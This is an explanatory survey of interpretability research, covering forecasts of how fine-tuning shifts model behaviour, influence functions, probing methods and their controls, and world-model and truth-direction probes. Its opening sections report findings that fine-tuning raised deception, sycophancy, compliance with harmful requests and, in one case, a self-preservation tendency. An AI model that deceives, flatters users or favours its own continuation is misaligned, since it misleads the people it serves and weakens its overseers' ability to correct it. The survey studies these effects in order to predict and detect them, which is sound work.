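Several groups tried to predict such effects in 2026. In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) examined how well these effects can be predicted before any training, mainly by reading the data. Their benchmark contains over 5,000 questions about whether fine-tuning a given model on a given data set will significantly increase a failure such as deception or sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear).

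The main measure is the probability that a forecaster gives a higher number to a random case in which the failure increased than to a random case in which it did not. Guessing scores 0.5. Seventeen leading language models, shown 100 of the training examples, scored between 0.48 and 0.65. A purpose-built system reached 0.80. It uses one language model to inspect the data set and another to rate how coherently and broadly the data pushes towards misbehaviour. A simple statistical model then combines these ratings with how often the failure appeared in earlier experiments and how often the target model already shows the failure.

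A second measure, the Brier score, is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0, so lower is better. The system scored 0.134. Always answering 50% would score 0.25, but the failure increased in only about 22% of the test cases, and someone who knew this could score 0.17 by always answering 22%. The system's score is about a fifth lower than that, which makes it useful but far from reliable. The system also predicts answers to multiple-choice questions. When Chen and colleagues used its ratings to remove suspect training examples, misaligned choices often became rarer, but the benefit in open conversations was unclear.

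In *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026), Hunter, Terry and colleagues studied 24 traits, including honesty, power-seeking and willingness to cooperate. They fine-tuned three models on 50 examples of one trait at a time and measured how the other traits changed. For example, training for cooperation made all three models more compliant with harmful requests, and training a model to claim sentience increased its tendency towards self-preservation.

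They then compared several ways of forecasting these changes. The table gives the rank correlation between forecast and result, where 1 means a perfect ordering and 0 means no relation.

| Basis of the forecast | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| The same fine-tuning on the other models | 0.71 |
| Telling the model in its instructions to show the trait | 0.58 |
| Average change when the same model was fine-tuned on other traits | 0.58 |
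| Judgement of Claude Opus 5.5 | about 0.35 |
| Fine-tuning on examples of no trait in particular | 0.34 |
| Correlations between traits in humans | 0.32 |
| The model's prediction about itself | 0.24 |

The third row is a baseline that ignores which trait the new training targets. It does as well as instructing the model to show the trait and better than Claude's judgement, so much of the change is a general drift that fine-tuning causes regardless of its content. In one of the models, the drift led back towards its state before it was trained as an assistant. The best method requires running the whole experiment on other models first, and a correlation of 0.71 still leaves about half the variation in rank unexplained. Some of the unexplained variation may be chance, because Hunter and colleagues ran each combination of trait, method and model only once.

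A model's activations can also help forecasters predict its behavior. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) reports that activations on the test questions, recorded before fine-tuning, could predict how well aligned the answers would be afterwards. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied whether a model that learns a habit under one set of instructions, such as mentioning goblins, will show it under others. They averaged the model's activations under each set of instructions and measured the distance to its average under no special instructions. The greater the distance, the more closely the habit stayed tied to the instructions used in training. Across 120 fine-tuned models, the correlation averaged 0.72 for one base model and 0.59 for the other.

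They also tested the relation by intervention. Before teaching a model any habits, they trained it to respond under playful instructions the same way it did without instructions, which brought the two averages closer together. The habits it then learned under the playful instructions spread more widely. The correlation is therefore less likely to be a coincidence, although the extra training may have changed other things too.

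The most accurate forecasts come from Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, who used part of the outcome to predict the rest. They fine-tuned five models on bad advice about one topic, such as medicine, and measured the rate of bad advice on that topic ($p_{\text{in}}$) and on another, such as do-it-yourself repairs ($p_{\text{out}}$). The two rates were related approximately by

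$$\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{out}}) \approx \alpha + \beta\,\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{in}})$$

Here $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a rate into a position on the bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. If α were −0.5 and β 0.6, a model that gave bad medical advice 50% of the time would give bad repair advice 31% of the time, and a model that gave bad medical advice 84% of the time would give bad repair advice 54% of the time.

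For each pair of topics, much the same line fitted different models, training lengths and learning rates. When Mukherjee and colleagues predicted the results of a model they had left out of the fit, the line typically explained 67% of the variation in unsafe answers and 94% of the variation in sycophantic ones. In one of the exceptions, unsafe behaviour spread from sports to medicine much less than in the other models. Fine-tuning only the last three layers also gave a flatter line for unsafe advice, meaning that it spread less to other topics for the same rate on the training topic.

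These forecasts need more information than the others. Someone must already have fine-tuned the model, measured its behaviour on the training topic, and obtained results from other models for the same pair of topics. The line helps developers predict kinds of misbehaviour they already know to measure, but it cannot reveal others.

### Tracing behaviour back to the training data

Another approach traces a surprising answer back to the training documents that caused it. The simplest method searches the training text for passages that match the answer word for word. Barez and colleagues describe one such tool, OLMoTrace, and note that it works well for memorised text but cannot explain how a model combined several sources in a translation or a chain of reasoning.

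Influence functions do not need matching words. They estimate how an answer would change if one training document had counted slightly more. Let $L$ be the loss on that document, $M$ the quantity of interest, such as the loss on a particular answer, and θ the parameters. The influence of the document is

$$I = -\,\nabla_\theta M^{\top}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta L$$

The gradient $\nabla_\theta L$ measures how the loss on the document changes with each parameter. The matrix $H$ measures how sharply the total training loss curves around the trained parameters, and its inverse converts the document's gradient into a shift in the parameters. The gradient $\nabla_\theta M$ converts that shift into a change in the answer.

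Suppose a model with one parameter, θ, trains on the numbers 2, 4 and 9, and its loss on each is half the squared distance from θ. Training sets θ to the mean, 5. The curvature is 1 and the gradient for the number 9 is 5 − 9 = −4, so the influence of that number on θ is +4. Removing it lowers its weight from one third to zero, and the influence-function formula predicts that θ falls by 4/3, to 3.67. The true mean of 2 and 4 is 3. The formula underestimates the fall because it assumes that the effect on θ is proportional to the change in weight, which is accurate only for small changes. This particular error shrinks with millions of examples, because each has little weight.

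The formula also introduces errors when applied to language models because it assumes that training has reached a minimum of the loss, which it rarely does, and that $H$ has an inverse, which it often lacks. According to Barez and colleagues, the original method performs poorly in practice for these reasons. Newer versions instead estimate how the parameters would shift if the document counted more while the model stayed close to its current parameters and predictions. This shift is well defined for any trained model, but it describes a small adjustment to the finished model, which can differ from the effect of leaving the document out of training from the start.

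The matrix is also far too large to compute. It would have about 5.6 trillion entries for a single feed-forward weight matrix in the smallest GPT-2, with 768 inputs and 3,072 outputs. A common shortcut ignores interactions between layers and replaces each layer's part with two smaller matrices, which in this example have about 10 million entries in total. Grosse and colleagues used a refinement of this shortcut in 2023 to apply influence functions to large language models.

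Barez and colleagues give an example of what such methods find. A model translated a short English passage about playing frisbee with a dog into Chinese, and one influential training document was a clumsy bilingual text about a pop star's career. The text involved translation but had a different subject from the prompt, so the model seems to have drawn on it for how to translate. But particular content can also matter for general skills. Barez and colleagues cite a 2022 finding by Razeghi and colleagues that models did better at arithmetic problems when the terms in them were frequent in the training data.

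Influence estimates also vary between training runs because of chance factors such as the order of the data. The BERT experiment suggests that this is hard to avoid, because the same sentence pairs can produce a model that follows the shortcut in one run and one that relies partly on grammar in another. No pair therefore has a fixed effect on how a model handles swapped subjects and objects. To account for this variation, some methods average over several trained models, and others estimate how a document changes the whole range of possible results. These methods give a steadier account of what a data set tends to produce, but are less useful for explaining why a particular model behaves as it does.

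Even a perfect measure of how much each training example influenced a model's behavior would not show what the model learned from those examples. In the insecure-code experiment, researchers knew which 6,000 examples caused the change because they had fine-tuned a finished model on them. They still had to run control experiments to find out what the model might have learned.

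## How does a probe work, and what does its accuracy measure?

Probing examines the activations inside a single trained model, whereas the control experiments on insecure code compared the behaviour of models after different training. Researchers choose a property of the text, such as whether "love" is a noun or a verb in a given sentence, and train a probe to predict it from the model's activations. If the probe succeeds on new sentences, the activations carry information about the property, though it is harder to say what this implies about the model.

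### Training a probe

Kunz (2024) describes a typical case in *Understanding Large Language Models*. A researcher takes sentences in which annotators have marked each word's part of speech and runs them through a model such as BERT. For each word, she saves the vector that the model computes at a given layer, such as layer 3. If the model splits a word into several tokens, she can add up their vectors. Each vector and its part-of-speech label form one training example for the probe.

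For a yes-or-no property the usual probe is logistic regression:

$$p(\text{noun} \mid h) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

Here h is the activation vector, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a constant. Training adjusts w and b to lower the average of −ln p, where p is the probability assigned to the correct label. Language models are trained with the same loss. If h were (2, −1), w were (1.5, 0.5) and b were −1, the weighted sum would be 3 − 0.5 − 1 = 1.5 and the probability would be 0.82. The weights w define a direction, and the probe's output depends only on how far the activation lies along it. For a property with more than two possible values, the probe computes a score for each value using a separate list of weights, then converts the scores into probabilities with softmax.

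The researcher then measures accuracy on sentences left out of the probe's training, and repeats the procedure at other layers. Kunz cites Tenney and colleagues, who found in 2019 that different properties are easiest to predict at different depths of BERT. From the shallowest layers to the deepest, the order was parts of speech, grammatical relations, names, semantic roles (who did what to whom) and which expressions refer to the same thing.

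The choice of token can matter more than the choice of layer. Dimofte, Bau and colleagues (2026), in *Model Internals Speak Volumes*, studied models that reason in writing about how to cross a small grid. A probe used an activation from partway through the reasoning to predict which of four moves the model would choose if it had to answer immediately. In the open model GPT-OSS-20B, accuracy barely changed between layers 11 and 20. At layer 15, however, a linear probe scored 80% at tokens where another readout suggested that the model was close to producing words about direction, while a similar probe scored 66% at random tokens. A badly chosen token can therefore make a property look absent.

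### Linear and non-linear probes

Logistic regression is a linear probe because it separates the two answers with a flat boundary. Some properties can't be separated this way. Suppose one entry of the vector is 1 for questions and another is 1 for negated sentences, and the probe must detect sentences that are one or the other but not both. It should output yes for (1, 0) and (0, 1), and no for (0, 0) and (1, 1). No weighted sum with a single threshold does this, but a probe with two hidden units can, by adding the entries and subtracting 2 when both are 1.

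When a linear probe succeeds, the property lies along a fixed direction, where the model's own heads and units could easily read it, since they also begin by multiplying the activation vector by fixed weights. Testing whether they do requires interventions. If a non-linear probe succeeds where a linear one fails, the property is computable from the activation, but the probe may have done part of the computing. Barez and colleagues advise extra caution in this case, citing work by Sutter and colleagues showing that a sufficiently complex mapping can match even a randomly initialised network to an algorithm of interest.

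A failed probe is only weak evidence that a property is absent. It may be present in a form that this type of probe cannot use, or at another layer or token.

### Why a perfect probe would not tell us about the model

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, treat probing as an attempt to measure how much information a representation R, such as an activation vector, carries about a property T:

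$$I(T;R) = H(T) - H(T \mid R)$$

H(T) is the uncertainty about the property before anyone looks at the activations, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. For English parts of speech, H(T) was 3.61 bits, and a probe on a multilingual version of BERT reduced the uncertainty to 0.23 bits. A probe's average loss cannot be lower than H(T | R), so a probe with a lower loss gives a closer estimate. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that researchers should use the most accurate probe they can train, however complex.

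But this definition has the awkward result that an untrained network's activations can contain as much information about the property as a trained model's. A model computes its activations from the sentence S, and processing cannot add information about the property, so I(T;R) is at most I(T;S). If different sentences always produce different activations, the sentence could in principle be recovered from the activations, so no information is lost and the two quantities are equal. The same reasoning applies to an untrained network if it also keeps sentences distinct.

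Suppose a prompt contains the number 7,919. A strong enough probe could recover the digits from the activations and correctly compute whether the number is prime, even if the language model had never computed anything about primes. Pimentel and colleagues point out that perfect probes would teach us about language but nothing about the model.

In practice, probes have limited complexity and training data, so their accuracy measures how *easily* they can extract a property. This is still worth measuring, because the model's later layers are also limited in what they can extract. Pimentel and colleagues agree but note that ease is difficult to define. Counting a probe's layers is not enough, since a network with one hidden layer can approximate almost any function if the layer is wide enough.

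### Control tasks and selectivity

A probe for parts of speech can do well by memorising vocabulary. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) explains that such a probe may simply learn that the activation for "walk" goes with the label "verb". To measure how well a probe can memorise, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, assigned each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and used it for every occurrence, so "walk" might count as a preposition throughout. A probe can predict these labels only by recognising the word and memorising its label. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the random ones.

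Hewitt and Liang tested probes on ELMo, a 2018 language model that is not a transformer. ELMo's activations have 1,024 entries and the data set uses 45 parts of speech, so a linear probe has about 46,000 parameters, while a probe with 1,000 hidden units has about 1.07 million.

| Probe | Accuracy on real labels (%) | Accuracy on random labels (%) | Selectivity (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
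| 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The probe with 1,000 hidden units gets 973 of 1,000 real labels right, one more than the linear probe. It also gets 928 of 1,000 random labels right, compared with 712 for the linear probe, so it is far less selective. It could have memorised most of the real labels, though this does not prove that it did, and its one extra correct answer is poor evidence about ELMo. Reducing the hidden units from 1,000 to 10 made the probe more selective and barely reduced its accuracy. Dropout, a popular method that randomly switches off parts of the probe during training, did not make it more selective.

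In company names such as "Environmental Systems Co.", the larger probe also often labelled "Systems" as a plural name instead of a singular one. Hewitt and Liang suspect that the probe created this category itself by combining separate signs that a word is plural and that it is a name. Pimentel and colleagues reply that the larger probe makes fewer mistakes overall, so it is less misleading than the smaller one. They also object to penalising memorisation, because knowing a language includes remembering words.

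Another difficulty is that accuracy on the random labels depends on the activations as well as the probe. Linear probes on ELMo's first layer were slightly more accurate than those on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but less selective (26.0 points against 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer's accuracy is higher because words are easier to recognise from it. From the first layer to the second, accuracy fell by 0.6 points on the real labels and 6.0 on the random labels, so selectivity rose only because words became harder to recognise. The higher selectivity therefore does not show that the second layer represents grammar better.

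Selectivity can also contradict other checks. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a method that gets labels from the language model through a prompt, without a separate classifier. Its accuracy was 74.5% on random labels, 19.8 points lower than on real ones. That gap made it the least selective probe in the comparison, although another test had indicated the opposite.

### Counting the bits

In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) measure the effort a probe needs as well as its final accuracy. They imagine that Alice has the activations and the labels, Bob has only the activations, and Alice must send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible.

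She sends the first 0.1% of the labels without compression. With 45 possible labels, each takes about 5.5 bits. Alice and Bob then train identical probes on these labels and use the probes' predictions to compress the next block. A label to which the probe gave probability one half takes one bit, and a label it was almost sure of takes almost none. They retrain on everything sent so far, and continue with blocks that roughly double the total each time. The full message has length

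$$L = n \log_2 K + \sum_{j=2}^{B} \log_2 \frac{1}{q_j}$$

where n is the number of labels in the first block, K the number of possible labels and B the number of blocks. The term $q_j$ is the probability that the probe, trained on all the blocks before block j, gives to the correct labels in block j. Finzi and colleagues used the same idea to estimate how much a language model absorbs from its training text. If a property is easy to extract, the probe becomes accurate early and most of the labels are cheap to send.

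Voita and Titov repeated the ELMo experiment with a probe that has two hidden layers of 1,000 units. Layer 0 holds word vectors that do not yet depend on the sentence. The lengths are in thousands of bits.

| Layer | Accuracy on real labels (%) | Accuracy on random labels (%) | Length for real labels | Length for random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7 | 96.3 | 173 | 302 |
| 1 | 97.5 | 91.9 | 96 | 515 |
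| 2 | 97.3 | 89.4 | 115 | 717 |

At layer 0 the probe was more accurate on the random labels than on the real ones. This makes sense because "love" has the same vector there whether it is a noun or a verb, but its random label never changes. The message for the random labels was still much longer, since the probe needed more examples to learn them. Voita and Titov tried ten probe designs on this layer, and the real labels had the shorter message in all of them, even though accuracy was higher on the random labels in eight.

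The lengths were also more stable than the accuracies. Whether layer 1 or layer 2 had the higher accuracy on real labels depended on the random seed, but layer 1 consistently had the shorter message. A second way of measuring length, which counts the bits needed to send the probe itself, gave similar results. This method also removes hidden units that the probe does not need. At layer 0, it left 33 and 49 units in the probe's two hidden layers for real labels, and 214 and 137 for random ones.

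Pimentel and colleagues found that ease lacked a definition, and description length offers one. The length still depends on the type of probe and the data set, so researchers can compare lengths only when both are the same. A short message shows that the labels follow an easily learned pattern in the activations, but it doesn't identify the pattern.

### Comparing with simpler representations

Another check is to train the same probe on a network that has learned little or nothing. Voita and Titov kept ELMo's word vectors but replaced all the weights above them with random ones. On a larger data set, probes for parts of speech reached 91.3% accuracy from the word vectors alone, 95.7% from the first random layer and 97.8% from the first trained layer. So about two thirds of the trained layer's improvement over the word vectors was possible without training the layers above them. Random layers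 still mix information from neighbouring words into each vector, and the probe can learn to use it. The difference was clearer in description length, which was 462 thousand bits for the word vectors, 294 thousand for the random layer and 192 thousand for the trained layer.

Pimentel and colleagues compared multilingual BERT with fastText, a method that gives each word a single vector regardless of context. Probes on BERT left less uncertainty about parts of speech than probes on fastText in only five of eleven languages. In Finnish, for instance, 0.25 bits remained with BERT and 0.19 with fastText. By their own information argument, BERT's activations cannot contain less information than the word alone, so the result must reflect how hard it was for probes to learn from a limited number of examples. BERT did better in all eleven languages when the probes identified grammatical relations between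 words, but its largest advantage, in English, was only 12% of the total uncertainty.

A probe's accuracy depends partly on the property it predicts. Most words have one usual part of speech, so a probe can predict a word's part of speech well without any context. High accuracy on such a task is weak evidence about how a model processes sentences.

### Could a probe succeed by reading the neighbouring words?

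Kunz and Kuhlmann (2020), in *Classifier Probes May Just Learn from Linear Context Features*, trained probes to identify a word's neighbours from its activation. They found that the activations of models such as BERT and ELMo contain considerable information about those neighbours.

Suppose an activation recorded only a word and its neighbours. A probe could still learn that words after "the" are usually nouns and words after "they" are usually verbs. It could then beat fastText, which has no information about neighbours, and an untrained network that recorded them less clearly. It could also appear selective, because neighbours don't help predict random labels, and its description length could be short, because the rules are simple. The probe could therefore pass all the usual checks even if the model itself represented no grammar. Kunz and Kuhlmann conclude that such checks help estimate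 how hard a task is to learn, but do not justify claims about the linguistic structure a model encodes.

In her thesis, Kunz calls all the common controls insufficient and proposes harder tests, whose examples differ systematically from the training examples. A researcher could train a probe only on words used as their most common part of speech and test it only on words used as a rarer one. "Love" might then always be a noun in training and a verb in the test, so a memorised label would always be wrong. Other tests use short sentences for training and long ones for testing, or use grammatically related words that are close together for training and ones that are far apart for testing.

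These tests make shortcuts less useful, but they are not always conclusive. A probe may fail because it learned a shortcut from its easy training examples, even though the activations contain the property. It may also pass a test with one kind of shift and fail on another, as Boglioni and colleagues found for fine-tuned language models.

### Confounds in the data

A control task can expose only the shortcut it was designed for. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) addresses a shortcut based on position. Its probes predict whether an activation copied from a model's written reasoning will help the model reach the right answer in another run. Activations from earlier in the reasoning help more often, so a probe could do well by detecting only how early an activation occurred.

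Assigning each word a random label would not show whether a probe relies on position, so the study shuffled the real labels among activations at the same position. A probe trained on the shuffled labels could still learn which positions have higher success rates, but nothing else about success. Probes trained on the real labels scored higher in all 50 comparisons at the main layers, by an average of 0.28 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 for Qwen 2.5 7B, on a measure where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. They had therefore found something besides position.

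Particular words in the input can also reveal the answer to a probe. *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (2026) examined linear probes that identify the relation between two entities. It traced each prediction back to the tokens that contributed to it and found that such revealing words had some influence on the predictions but were not their main basis.

In *LLMs Explain't*, Abdelhalim, Edinger and colleagues (2026) tried to find out how language models represent abstraction, such as the fact that a Labradoodle is a dog, but failed because of problems like these. They first looked for attention heads that link "Labradoodle" to "dog". This assumes that the vector at the position of "dog" still stands for "dog" in deeper layers, but by the middle layers the vectors had become much less similar to the original word vectors. The attention patterns also still looked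 linguistically meaningful after the researchers shuffled the word vectors or added noise. The loss of similarity is less conclusive than they suggest, since a probe may still be able to identify a word from a vector that has changed a lot. But their results undermine the practice of inferring relations between words directly from pictures of attention.

They next tried to predict the properties that people associate with a concept from BERT's vector for the word. On a data set that lists 2,526 properties for 541 concepts, the method scored 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1 that measures how well its top ten predictions match people's answers. Each concept has so few properties that the method scored only 0.27 when the researchers gave it the correct ones as input, so 0.25 was a good score. But the score fell only to 0.23 when they replaced the correct categories with random ones, so that a dog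 might no longer count as an animal. A good score was therefore not evidence that the vectors encode abstraction.

Abdelhalim and colleagues also write that shuffling all the properties gave nearly the same scores, but in their own figures the score fell from 0.25 to 0.10. The vectors evidently carry some information about the properties. Randomizing the categories may have had little effect partly because the other properties, which also count towards the score, stayed correct.

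### Recommended practice

Barez and colleagues recommend that researchers report results on control tasks and use the simplest probe that works, unless they can justify a more complex one. Researchers should describe how accuracy changes across layers instead of reporting only the best layer, and check that the findings hold for different random seeds and data splits. They should state clearly that a successful probe shows that information is present, not that the model uses it, and test any claim about use with an intervention. Barez and colleagues also suggest comparing probes with ones trained on random representations, and considering description length.

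They consider probing most useful for generating hypotheses and advise against concluding from a probe's low accuracy that a model does not encode a property. Their standards do not explicitly require test data that differ systematically from the training data, so a probe could meet the standards and still rely on the kind of shortcut Kunz describes.

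## What have probes shown about world models and truth?

Some researchers use probes to test whether a language model represents the situation behind its text, such as the position on a game board, and whether it represents a statement as true. Many call a representation of that situation a world model. They disagree about what counts as one, and the same network can pass one test for a world model and fail another.

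### A model trained on lists of moves

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. Each new disc must trap a line of the opponent's discs between itself and another disc of its own colour, and the trapped discs change colour. A move can therefore change squares far from where the disc lands.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer called Othello-GPT to continue lists of Othello moves. It has eight layers, a residual stream of 512 entries and a vocabulary of 60 tokens, one for each square except the four that hold discs from the start. The training data contained no boards, colours or rules. After training on 20 million randomly generated legal games, the model's top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% for an untrained copy. Memorisation alone does not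 explain this accuracy, since another copy trained without any games that began with one of the four possible first moves still had an error rate of only 0.02% on the full test set.

They then trained probes to predict whether each square was black, white or empty. The best linear probe got 20.4% of the squares wrong, not much better than the 26.7% for a linear probe on an untrained network. A non-linear probe with one hidden layer got only 1.7% wrong. The same kind of probe got at least 25.4% wrong on the untrained network, so the low error rate evidently came from training making the board much easier to extract, not just from the probe computing the board from a record of the moves.

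Li and colleagues edited this information to test whether the model uses it. They chose one disc in an unfinished game and adjusted the activations by gradient descent until the probe's output changed to the other colour. They repeated the edit at each later layer, because the model otherwise partly undid it. They compared the model's top predictions with the legal moves on the edited board. Over 1,000 positions, the predictions contained an average of 0.12 errors, counting both missing and illegal moves, compared with 2.68 without the edit. The method worked equally well on 1,000 boards that no legal game can produce, with 0.06 errors instead of 2.59.

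This test is stricter than probing because a model passes only if it contains a record of the board and changes its predictions correctly when someone changes that record.

### "Mine" and "yours"

The linear probes failed because they had the wrong labels, although their failure had suggested that Othello-GPT represents the board in a complicated form. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, relabelled each disc as belonging to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"). The table shows the accuracy at the best layer.

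| Method | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Guessing each square's most common state at that point in the game | 61.8 |
| Linear probe for black, white or empty | 75.0 |
| Non-linear probe for black, white or empty | 98.7 |
| Linear probe for mine, yours or empty | 99.6 |

A square is black if it is "mine" on black's turn or "yours" on white's turn. No single weighted sum can detect this either-or pattern, which also appeared in the earlier example of questions and negated sentences. A non-linear probe can combine ownership with whose turn it is, so it succeeded with either set of labels. The new labels suit the game because the rules are the same for both players, but researchers had naturally started with the colours they saw.

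Knowing the directions also made editing simpler. Instead of gradient descent, Nanda and colleagues added a multiple of one direction to the residual stream at each layer:

$$x' = x + \alpha d$$

Here x is the activation vector, d is the direction for "mine", "yours" or "empty", and α is the strength of the edit. Changing a disc's colour this way led to 0.10 errors on average, about the same as editing by gradient descent. Erasing a disc led to 0.02 errors, compared with 2.73 without the edit.

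The model's board representation does not explain everything the model does, however. From about the middle of the game, the model often computed the correct set of legal moves before the layer where probes could first read the whole board correctly. Late in the game, most of the few empty squares are legal moves, so a simpler rule may be enough. Yet editing the board representation still changed the late predictions, with 0.11 errors instead of 1.99. Nanda and colleagues suggest that the model contains several circuits for the same task.

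Othello-GPT is a small, single-purpose model, but the result extends to other designs. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on the game, including Llama 2 and Mistral, and found that they represented similar features of the board.

### Places and dates

In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) tested whether Llama 2, a family of general-purpose language models, represents where places are in the world. They ran the names of 39,585 places through each model, saved the activation at the last token of each name, and trained linear probes to predict latitude and longitude from those activations. In the largest model, with 70 billion parameters, the predictions explained 91% of the variation in the true coordinates. For places within New York City, many of them obscure, the predictions explained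 only 36%. Similar probes explained 84% of the variation in when historical figures died and 89% in when songs, films and books came out. Non-linear probes did little better than linear ones.

A probe can produce an accurate map even if the model doesn't contain one. If the model represented only which country each place is in, with a separate direction for each country, a probe for latitude could give the direction for France a weight of 46 and the one for Japan a weight of 36. It would then place every French town at the latitude of central France, which is accurate enough for a good score, but the probe would have learned those latitudes from its training labels.

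Gurnee and Tegmark tested this by leaving out one country at a time when they trained the probe. For each place, they measured the share of other places whose predicted locations were closer to its true location than its own predicted location was. Guessing would give 0.5. For the largest model, the share was 0.07 when the country was in the probe's training data and 0.16 when it was not. The probes tended to put the missing country in the right direction from the others but at the wrong coordinates. They call this weak evidence that the model has coordinates of its own, which the probe learns to convert into latitude and longitude. A hierarchy of regions that cross national borders could produce the same result.

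Gurnee and Tegmark also found single units that respond to place or date. Fixing the activation of one such unit in the smallest Llama 2 model changed the decade the model predicted for a well-known song, film and book, so the unit can affect answers about dates. The experiment does not show that the model uses a map to reason about distances or routes. The researchers describe their findings as basic ingredients of a world model.

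### Can a model know where it is without having a map?

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) argue that legal moves and accurate probes are not enough to show that a model has learned a world model. In one hypothetical game, players drop discs into seven columns, each 1,000 squares high, until the board is full. A model that ignores the board and picks a column at random would make a legal move more than 99% of the time, because columns are rarely full.

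They therefore use two tests that compare whole continuations instead of single moves. In the compression test, the model should allow the same continuations after two sequences that lead to the same situation. In the distinction test, it should allow different continuations after two sequences that lead to different situations. By this standard, a model has a world model if its predictions depend on the current situation, regardless of how the sequence reached it.

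Vafa and colleagues trained transformers on directions for taxi journeys in Manhattan. Each example gives a starting point, a destination and a list of compass directions. One model trained on shortest routes, one on shortest routes with simulated traffic, and one on random walks. The table gives percentages. Some continuations are possible from one place but not from another, and the last column gives the share of these that the model correctly identifies as such.

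| Training routes | Next turn is legal | Probe finds current intersection | Compression | Distinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 100 | 91 | 10 | 20 |
| Shortest, with traffic | 100 | 92 | 5 | 24 |
| Random walks | 100 | 99 | 50 | 100 |

A linear probe could thus find the current intersection almost every time, even though the model often treated two routes to the same intersection differently. The compression test is strict, since a pair of routes fails if the model allows even one of 30 sampled continuations after one route but not the other. The scores also depend on how probable a turn must be to count as allowed. With a very low threshold, the random-walk model scores 99% on compression, but its distinction score falls to 11%.

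The models' behaviour gives a more practical reason to doubt their maps. When Vafa and colleagues replaced 1% of the chosen turns with random legal ones, the share of valid journeys from the shortest-route model fell from 99% to 69%, and when they replaced 10%, it fell below 10%. The random-walk model still produced 97% valid journeys when they replaced half of its turns. Its training routes had included recoveries from odd positions, while those of the other models had rarely left the best route.

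Vafa and colleagues also ran their tests on two versions of Othello-GPT. The version trained on random games scored 98% on compression, and detours hardly affected it. The version trained on about 112,000 championship games scored 0%. When they replaced a tenth of its moves with other legal ones, it completed only 5% of games validly. Li and colleagues' non-linear probes had reached a respectable 90.6% accuracy on this version, but that still leaves an average of six squares wrong on each board. (Some of the errors may be the probe's own.)

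### Kepler without Newton

A later paper, *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025), sets a higher standard. A model that has learned how a domain works should use that knowledge when it learns a new task from little data. For example, Kepler's ellipses predict only orbits, while Newton's laws also predict much else. The paper's method, called an inductive bias probe, fine-tunes the model, which an ordinary probe does not do.

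Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on ten million simulated solar systems. Its predictions explained more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions. They then fine-tuned it to predict the force on each planet, which under Newton's law depends only on the two masses and the distance between planet and sun. It predicted the forces poorly. They searched for a formula that matched these predictions and found a different one for each of five samples of solar systems, including the cosine of the cosine of 2.19 times a mass. The same search found the correct law every time when applied to a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities.

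Vafa and colleagues found a similar weakness in models trained on Othello. After fine-tuning on arbitrary yes-or-no labels for boards, a transformer gave the same answer to two games with the same board about 70% of the time, no more often than a network with no previous training on Othello. Models fine-tuned to reconstruct the board often got squares wrong but still produced a board with exactly the same legal moves as the real one. They conclude that the models group together boards that allow the same next moves.

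This result is compatible with the accurate linear probes because the experiments measure different things. The activations may contain the board along with other information, such as the order of the moves, and a model fine-tuned on a small data set may learn to use either. A model can therefore use the board to predict the next move but not rely on it in a new task.

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) argues that the planetary result came from the design of the model. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own token with random starting values, so the tokens for neighbouring positions were initially as unrelated as those for distant ones. After training, a linear probe on the token vectors explained only 86% of the variation in position, and points on a circular orbit became four blurred clouds. A model that represents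 position this poorly can hardly compute distances, let alone forces.

Liu and colleagues instead supplied the coordinates as continuous numbers and added noise during training to stop small errors from accumulating. They then varied how many past positions the model received. With a long history, it fitted an ellipse to the past positions and continued the curve, but with only the most recent positions, it developed representations of the forces. This makes sense because over short time steps the next position depends only on the current and previous ones. Both methods predict the orbit, so good predictions alone would not reveal which one a model had learned.

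### A direction for truth

Truth is a harder case than a game board, because a statement can be true, plausible and popular all at once. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark studied it in *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), using simple statements such as "The city of Paris is in France". They saved a language model's activations at the end of each statement and subtracted the average for false statements from the average for true ones:

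$$d = \bar h_{\text{true}} - \bar h_{\text{false}}$$

The product d · h then scores a new statement with activation h, and a threshold on the score classifies the statement as true or false. In large enough models, true and false statements separated clearly along such directions, and probes trained on one topic often worked on others. Marks and Tegmark could also shift activations along the direction to make a model treat false statements as true, or true statements as false.

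This method needs labels, which people cannot supply for questions they are unable to answer. Burns and colleagues proposed a way round this in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022). They turn each question into a pair of texts, one answering yes and the other no. A probe gives each text a probability of being true, p⁺ and p⁻, and training lowers the loss

$$\left(p^{+} - (1 - p^{-})\right)^2 + \min(p^{+}, p^{-})^2$$

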